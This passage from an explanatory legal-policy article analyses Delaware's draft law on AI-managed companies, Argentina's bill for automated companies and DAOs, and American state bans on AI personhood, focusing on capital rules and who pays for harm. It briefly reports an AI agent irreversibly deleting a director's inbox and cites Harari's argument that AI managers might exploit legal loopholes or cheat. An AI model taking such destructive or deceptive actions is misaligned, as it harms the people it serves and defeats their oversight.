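A dissolved AIC pays its creditors before its owner. If it publishes a notice in a newspaper, people with claims it doesn't know about have three years to sue. But the parent may delete the records two years after the trial, so someone who sues in the third year might find them gone. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law, possibly during those three years, and it has no rule for claims still open then.

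### The five-part capital test

At all times, an AIC must:

1. be able to continue in business;
2. have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
3. be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
4. have total assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount;
5. hold at least that minimum amount in cash or similar assets.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose she chooses $100,000 for Ovenbird, which has assets of $500,000 and liabilities of $350,000. To pass the fourth part, Ovenbird needs assets of more than $350,000 + $100,000 = $450,000. It passes by $50,000, so its parent could take out slightly less than that as profit.

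Then a restaurant claims that one of Ovenbird's ovens ruined an $80,000 kitchen. This is a contingent liability, a debt that Ovenbird will owe only if something happens, here if the restaurant wins. The draft counts such liabilities:

$350,000 + $80,000 + $100,000 = $530,000

Ovenbird has only $500,000, so it fails, and the parent must add more than $30,000.

That calculation counts the claim in full, but the draft doesn't specify how to value a claim that may fail. If Ovenbird's accountant gives the restaurant a 25% chance of winning and counts the claim as $20,000, the total is $470,000 and Ovenbird still passes. The parent would prefer discounting the claim, so the state should choose a method before the trial starts.

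The fifth part prevents Ovenbird from counting unsold ovens toward the minimum. Unrestricted bank balances and very short-term securities count as cash or its equivalent. The definition doesn't mention stablecoins, although the investor Mark Cuban had suggested in April that a state let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Delaware's governor replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project.

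No rule requires an AIC to keep its minimum capital where its agent can't spend it. Ovenbird's agent could spend the whole $100,000 in an afternoon, and it would break the capital rule only after the money was gone. The draft contains no spending cap or rate limit, so an AIC could repeat Knight Capital's mistake of relying on someone to notice when something goes wrong. The committee could add limits when it approves an application.

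### When the owner has to pay

The parent is not liable for Ovenbird's debts merely because it owns Ovenbird. If Ovenbird had enough capital when it acted, the parent is also not liable merely because Ovenbird was its tool or legal agent. This second protection matters because DeMott and others say the law should treat an AI as its user's instrument. Without it, a claimant could argue that the parent was the real user and Ovenbird was the user in name only.

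While Ovenbird is $30,000 short, the parent loses that protection for anything Ovenbird does. To hold the parent liable, a claimant must still prove that Ovenbird was in fact the parent's tool or agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the owner as shielded "except where it fails to capitalize the company", which overstates the loss of protection.

| Situation | Could the parent have to pay the claimant? |
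|---|---|
| Ovenbird had enough capital, and its agent made a costly mistake | Not as owner, but it may have to add capital |
| Ovenbird was short of capital when it acted | Yes, if it was the parent's tool or agent |
| The parent used Ovenbird for fraud or a "willful" violation of law | Yes, whatever Ovenbird's capital |
| The parent let Ovenbird act outside its stated purpose, and knew or should have known | Yes, whatever Ovenbird's capital |
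| The parent was itself careless, for example by choosing an agent it knew was faulty | Yes, under ordinary law |

The draft defines "willful" more broadly than usual, including violations that someone "should have known" were illegal. Since the AI is presumed to know whatever it can derive from its training, nearly any violation it commits might qualify. The parent would argue that it hadn't "used" Ovenbird to break the law if the agent acted on its own. The exception would stay narrow if a court accepted that argument, but otherwise little of the shield would remain.

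The duty to add capital is a bigger problem, because Ovenbird's creditors can enforce it themselves if the parent doesn't pay in what it owes. Delaware's ordinary limited liability company law has a similar rule. In one case on the Delaware Courts website, a lender sued a co-founder who had never paid in the money that was supposed to repay the loan. The co-founders in that case had agreed on the contribution, but an AIC's owner would owe whatever it took to pass the capital test.

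Suppose Ovenbird faces a $5 million claim after a fire instead of the $80,000 claim. It would need more than $5.45 million but has $500,000, so the parent would have to add more than $4.95 million. Read literally, the capital rule makes the parent pay nearly the entire claim. But the section on liability protects an owner from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a judge would have to decide which rule prevails.

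This supports law professor Ann Lipton's doubt about whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect. Jenkins (2026) reports her doubt in *Alternative Entities* but raises a different objection, asking why anyone would want a legal entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the owners' protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

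Whether it is too generous depends largely on how courts read the capital rule. If the parent owes only enough to restore Ovenbird's ordinary reserves, victims of a large accident could go unpaid. If the parent owes the $4.95 million, an ordinary limited liability company would protect it better, and few firms would apply. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to join, so the legislature needs to settle what the parent owes before it can expect many applicants.

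Even the strict reading leaves a loophole. Ovenbird's parent must be a company, and that company could have almost no assets even if its owners are wealthy. The draft requires proof that the parent has enough capital when it applies, but the continuing duty is to keep money in the AIC, not in the parent.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call an actor "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court orders. Such an actor has little reason to avoid damage it can't pay for. Cowen and Pearson trace the idea to the economist Steven Shavell and give the example of a ten-year-old, who may be influenced no more by a threat that a mistake will cost $10 million than by a threat of $10,000.

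The formula in the section on A-corps can be turned around to find how much capital is enough to deter a harmful act:

capital needed = gain from the act ÷ chance of having to pay

In the earlier example, an AI-run company could save $3,000 by not testing its phone chargers, but would then have a 30% chance of having to pay $50,000 for a fire. Skipping the tests is profitable unless the company has at least $3,000 ÷ 0.3 = $10,000 of capital. If the chance of having to pay falls to 5%, the formula gives $60,000. The company can't lose more than the $50,000 in damages, so no capital requirement would make the tests worthwhile without better detection or larger penalties.

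Compensating victims takes more money than deterring harm. With $10,000 of capital, the company has a reason to test its chargers, but if one catches fire anyway, the victim is $40,000 short.

The money also has to influence whoever makes the decision. Cowen and Pearson call the gap between what decides and what pays the "incidence problem". In an AIC, the agent decides and the parent pays. The A-corp's designers hope to influence the AI itself, but Delaware's draft doesn't depend on that. A parent that could lose $100,000 has a reason to choose a careful agent and give it sensible limits, whether or not the risk of loss affects the agent's behavior. Relying on the parent seems safer, although it can't foresee everything its agent will do.

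A high capital requirement can drive business to less regulated firms, as Cowen and Pearson say would happen to much bank lending if American banks had to hold 80% capital. They add that many banks met their legal requirements before the 2008 crisis and still turned out to have too little capital, partly because the rules missed some of their risks. An AIC's accounts could also miss risks. For example, if Ovenbird has sold a thousand dangerous ovens but none has caught fire yet, its accounts may show no claims.

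Insurance could cover rare, large claims without leaving millions of dollars idle. An earlier article on Technical.ly argued that an AI told to keep a company insured would have a reason to learn and obey the law, and that businesses already commonly demand insurance from one another. The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

Insurers may not be ready to sell this coverage. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes the pricing of this risk as unsettled and mentions an agent that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the people who run companies against lawsuits over their decisions. An AIC has no human directors to insure, and underwriters can't judge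 an AI manager by its career history.

### A budget without a company

A rival proposal would give the agent a budget but no company. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* models this on the *peculium*, a fund that the head of a Roman household let someone under his authority manage, often a son or an enslaved person. The head of the household still owned the fund, but the manager could trade with it, and an unpaid supplier could sometimes recover only what was in it.

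An AI agent's principal would put money into a separate account or wallet and sign a mandate listing what the agent may buy, from whom and in which countries. Software would limit each payment and total spending. The agent would need a person's approval to borrow, pledge assets or exceed a threshold. A lawyer or custodian could suspend the agent in an emergency, and an insurer could base its premium on the amount set aside.

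Suppose the restaurant equipment company doesn't use an AIC and instead gives its agent a $100,000 budget. The agent can't spend more than $100,000, but if it sells an oven that causes a fire and $250,000 in damage, the restaurant can sue the company for the full amount. A spending limit doesn't limit liability unless the law gives it that effect. Digital Bytes accepts that separating the money would not automatically exclude claims for fraud, negligence or anything the principal had authorised.

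Roman law was not always more lenient toward the principal. The jurist Gaius explained that a principal could owe more than the fund contained if he had ordered the deal or had appointed someone to run a shop or a ship. The equipment company did something very similar when it put an agent in charge of selling ovens, so under the Roman approach it might well have to pay the whole $250,000.

The modern *peculium* is less attractive to owners than an AIC but better for people the agent harms, because a solvent principal remains responsible. It also needs no new type of company. Its main strength is a set of limits, missing from Delaware's draft, that stop the agent before it has spent everything. Delaware's committee could require an AIC to use the same limits so that the capital would still be available to pay claims.

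## Argentina's bill for automated companies, and states that refuse AI personhood

Argentina's government wants to allow automated companies permanently and let their owners choose the amount of capital. It sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a new general companies law, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. Delaware's draft law would instead let an AI run a company during a supervised trial, and the state would set the minimum capital.

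President Javier Milei promoted the plan in the Financial Times on 4 June. He described "non-human corporations" that AI agents or robots would operate, and wrote that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required", Futurism reports. The bill keeps more people involved than his description suggests.

### What counts as an automated company

The Argentine government's bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), defines automated companies in one short article. Such a company does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles of association and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable, with its own assets, for damage its systems cause.

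The definition depends on whether the company needs workers, not on who makes the decisions. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager, would not qualify because it has human staff. A website might qualify if software fills every order, even if a human director chooses the stock and sets the prices. Customers can therefore learn from the label that a company has no staff, but not whether an AI is in charge.

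Under the article, the legal person is the company, not the AI it uses. An ordinary company would usually be liable for its software too, so the article mainly adds the label and some certainty that a company may operate without staff.

Under Article 1, a company needs "one or more persons" who agree to contribute to it. That person can be another company, so Milei is literally correct that human shareholders are not required. But the same is true of any subsidiary, and humans normally own the parent company, directly or through other companies. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that Milei's own article also said companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, which in anti-money-laundering rules means the people who ultimately own or control a company.

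Two companies might avoid having a human owner by owning each other, as Shawn Bayern suggested for American LLCs. The bill lets single-member companies be members of other single-member companies, and its section on relations between companies does not ban circular ownership. Under Article 3, a court could still disregard the companies if someone used them to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent.

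### The decentralised organisation and its four humans

The bill would also create a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO could run wholly or partly through its protocol, the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. Members could hold their shares as digital tokens and transfer them on a blockchain. The DAO would be liable for what the protocol does automatically.

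A DAO's founders would have to register the address and hash of its smart contract, so that customers could check that they are using the registered code. If the DAO replaced the contract, it would have 30 days to update the entry. The protocol would also have to link every token to an identified owner at all times, or the registry could strike the DAO off. This rule would have made it much easier to find the members of Ooki DAO, but it would also stop people from trading tokens anonymously, as they do in many existing DAOs.

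The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes four people whom the plan would keep responsible in some way:

| Person | When there must be one | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal representative | Always, in a DAO | Their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or breach of the law, the company's rules or their instructions |
| Promoter | When someone forms a DAO | The DAO's obligations from its formation, without limit |
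| Compliance officer | When anti-money-laundering rules apply to a DAO | Following those rules |
| Director | When a company's structure includes one | An AI that the director configures or supervises, according to legal commentary on the draft |

The promoter's unlimited liability is narrower than it seems, because it normally ends once the DAO is registered. Suppose a promoter owes programmers $40,000 when the DAO applies for registration. The promoter owes the money personally if the registration never goes through, but if it does, the DAO takes over the debt and the promoter is released. If a fault in the protocol later costs customers $2 million, they can normally claim only against the DAO's assets.

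The director's responsibility could matter more, because a director can change the agent's instructions after a complaint. But a director who set up the agent carefully might argue that she couldn't have foreseen what it did. The legal representative has an even easier defence if the agent acted alone, since the representative is liable only for specified kinds of misconduct.

### A company with almost no money

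The bill lets owners set a company's capital at any amount, and treats that amount mainly as a measure of the owners' rights against each other, not as a reserve for creditors. The company's public file would be free to read but would not include its accounts, so a customer could find out who owns the company but not whether it could pay a claim.

For the simplified type of company, the registry would check only the formalities and would have to register it within 24 hours. The registry could not add its own conditions, such as proof that someone can shut the agent down. The article on automated companies doesn't require a spending limit or a log either.

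Cheap, fast registration would make it easy to divide a business into small companies. The New York taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) had similarly spread his cabs across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs hit a pedestrian, the state's highest court refused to hold the owner liable just because the cab's company had too little money to pay for serious injuries.

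An owner of AI agents could put $1,000 in each of a hundred automated companies instead of $100,000 in one. If an agent caused $50,000 of damage, the victim might collect only $1,000. Article 3 of the bill might help, but judges would have to apply it restrictively, and the victim would have to go to court to use it.

### The bill in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think that automated companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

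The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Most of the speakers the Peronist opposition had proposed for that day's hearing strongly criticised it (La Prensa, *Senado*, 2026). One of them was Ricardo Nissen, who ran the companies regulator in Buenos Aires under the previous government. He had opposed an earlier type of simplified company as a tool for money laundering and tax evasion, and he called the new bill the consecration of companies "as a trap". His objection applies to any lightly regulated company, whether or not an AI runs it.

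The committee expected at least two more hearings before it issued a report. It heard from more specialists on 19 August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). That hearing is the latest reported step, and the bill remained in committee afterward. If the Senate passes the bill, the lower house must also approve it.

A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs, but would require them to have at least one identifiable, responsible human with a legal address in Argentina. Victims in Argentina would then have someone local to sue, although that person might have no more money than the company.

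### Would a company make an AI easier to punish?

In his Financial Times reply to Milei, Yuval Noah Harari argued that an AI might take risks or exploit loopholes that a human executive would avoid, because it doesn't risk prison for breaking the law (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). He also warned that non-human companies could donate to political campaigns, The Irish Times reports.

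Milei answered on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's statement *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that greater risks make a legal entity more useful, because it identifies the assets a victim can claim. If an AI cheated him, he said, he would prefer "a net worth against which I can establish claim" to no protection at all.

Victims have more protection now than this comparison suggests. If a person uses an agent in their own name and it cheats someone, the victim may be able to claim against everything that person owns. Putting the agent in a company usually limits the claim to the company's assets, which under the bill could be almost nothing. Milei's argument would be much stronger if the bill required capital or insurance. It would also be stronger for agents that currently have no known owner, if their operators registered them.

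Milei also accused Harari of contradicting himself by saying that prison can't deter an AI, but that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. Milei concluded that an AI with its existence at stake would obey the law and avoid risk. But, as with an A-corp, that motive encourages caution only while the company has money to lose.

Milei wrote that humans cheat too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies even after Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. But Enron is a poor example. One of its vice presidents, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the accounts, and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about twelve years in custody. An automated company has no employees who might notice a fraud and report it, and if nobody told the agent to cheat, there may be no one to imprison.

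People would still face punishment for using an automated company to commit a crime. Harari's objection applies mainly to harm that nobody ordered, and the threat of prison does little to prevent harm that nobody could foresee. Cases are harder when an owner suspects that the agent is cheating but doesn't check because the profits are good. Requiring a named director to review the agent's records would address this better than banning automated companies or allowing them without that requirement.

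Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, sided with Harari. The Next Web reports his view that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, and that developers should resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons with rights. This objection only partly applies to Argentina's bill, which gives legal standing to the company and treats the AI more or less like a laptop. It is a fairer objection to the phrase "non-human corporation", which could lead people to think the AI itself has rights and debts.

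### What Idaho, Utah and Ohio would forbid

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Under an Idaho law from 2022, AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A broader Utah law from 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, land, bodies of water or the weather. These lists suggest that lawmakers were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about software.

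Neither law mentions companies that an AI manages. A company with a human owner and an AI manager doesn't need the AI to be a person, so such a company doesn't obviously conflict with either law. Utah also lets DAOs register as entities with limited liability, under a separate law that took effect in 2024. Utah's ban on AI personhood would matter more if another country made an AI itself a legal person, because Utah's government bodies could not recognise that status.

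Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", deny them legal personhood and prevent them from owning property, including bank accounts. It would also bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. That last rule conflicts with Delaware's AIC and the A-corp, which both depend on an AI manager. Owners and users would generally be responsible for harm an AI caused. The bill will lapse when Ohio's legislative session ends this month unless lawmakers pass it.

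Ohio's approach would still let a company use an agent to negotiate or pay, as long as people filled the management roles. But a manager who approved everything the agent suggested would meet this requirement while adding little supervision.

### Trading where the law rejects the company

Suppose an Argentine automated company, Ceibo, sells phone chargers online, and one burns down a garage in Utah, causing $50,000 of damage. The garage's owner can sue Ceibo like any other foreign company, because Utah's ban on AI personhood does not apply to the company. American courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to decide whether its owners must pay its debts. Ceibo's owner would therefore normally keep the limited liability that Argentina gave them, even though Utah never agreed to the company having so little capital.

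If the bill became law, it would raise a different problem in Ohio. Courts usually leave the choice of a company's managers to the law of its home state or country, but Ohio might apply its ban to any company doing business there. The appointment of Ceibo's AI manager would then have no effect in Ohio, and Ceibo might try to escape a bad sale by arguing that nobody with authority had agreed to it. The argument should fail, because Ohio has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a company make contracts through software that isn't a manager.

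The greatest risk for Ceibo's owner may be in a country that refuses to recognise the company at all. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a German partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. If someone in Hamburg set up Ceibo over the internet and supervised its agent from home, a German court might treat Ceibo as German too and make the owner pay its debts. A 1954 treaty protects American companies from this treatment, so the owner of a Delaware AIC would probably be safer.

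German courts look for the place where managers turn decisions into daily business. That place is hard to identify when an agent makes the decisions on rented servers and no person is involved from week to week. A court would do better to ask where the people who control the agent live than where the servers are.

Milei has raised the same problem of personal liability. According to PYMNTS, his Financial Times article cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership. General partners don't have limited liability. Milei's bill would give it to DAO members in Argentina, but courts in other countries wouldn't have to recognize it.

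A company can't solve this with its own articles either. Marval notes that the bill would let a company use its articles to choose foreign law and arbitration for corporate disputes. That choice can govern a dispute between Ceibo's owners, but it doesn't bind the owner of the burnt garage, who never agreed to it.

### Competition between jurisdictions

Argentina is openly competing for these companies. According to Futurism, Milei wrote that the country intended to offer AI companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment", including a low corporate tax rate. Delaware also hopes to attract them. Both have a reason to keep their requirements light, because founders can form a company in one place and do business in another.

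Ralph Winter, an American law professor, argued in 1977 that this kind of competition could improve company law. He reasoned that investors would pay less for shares in a company formed under bad rules, so founders would choose good ones. But this mechanism protects only people who can refuse to invest. The owner of the garage didn't choose Ceibo's home country, and Ceibo's investors might prefer a law that leaves the victim with most of the loss.

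Harari made a similar point with a historical example. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as a pioneer of limited liability, which helped make Amsterdam rich. Harari replied that people felt the consequences most sharply in Jayakarta, the port in present-day Indonesia that the company captured and burnt in 1619, La Nación (2026) reports. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company powers to wage war and govern territory, which an AI-run company would not have. He is right about that difference, but the profits and the harm can still fall in different countries. Argentina would collect Ceibo's taxes while the fire damage was in Utah.

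European company law shows that competition between countries can weaken at least one safeguard, the minimum capital a company needs. In the *Centros* case, a Danish couple formed a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark had to let the company register a branch. Many German businesses later also used British companies this way, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needed only one euro. Denmark followed in 2014 with a one-krone company, but abolished it in 2019 after problems with fraud and unpaid taxes, so countries can reverse such changes. These companies had human managers, which limits the comparison with automated companies. A low minimum is also not always harmful, since 200,000 kroner would be too much for a translator and far too little for a chemical plant.

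A ban like Ohio's would not remove the pressure, because a founder in Ohio could form the company elsewhere and sell to the same customers. Regulating sales would be more effective. A state could require insurance from any company that sells chargers there, whether or not an AI runs it, just as countries generally require insurance for foreign cars on their roads.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive usually lets an injured person claim against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. An importer of Ceibo's chargers therefore has a reason to ask whether Ceibo tests them and can cover a claim if one causes a fire. The rule works less well when an agent sells something that needs no importer, such as investment advice, and takes payment in stablecoins. The customer's country could order banks and app stores not to deal with the seller, but an agent that sells through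 its own website may need neither.
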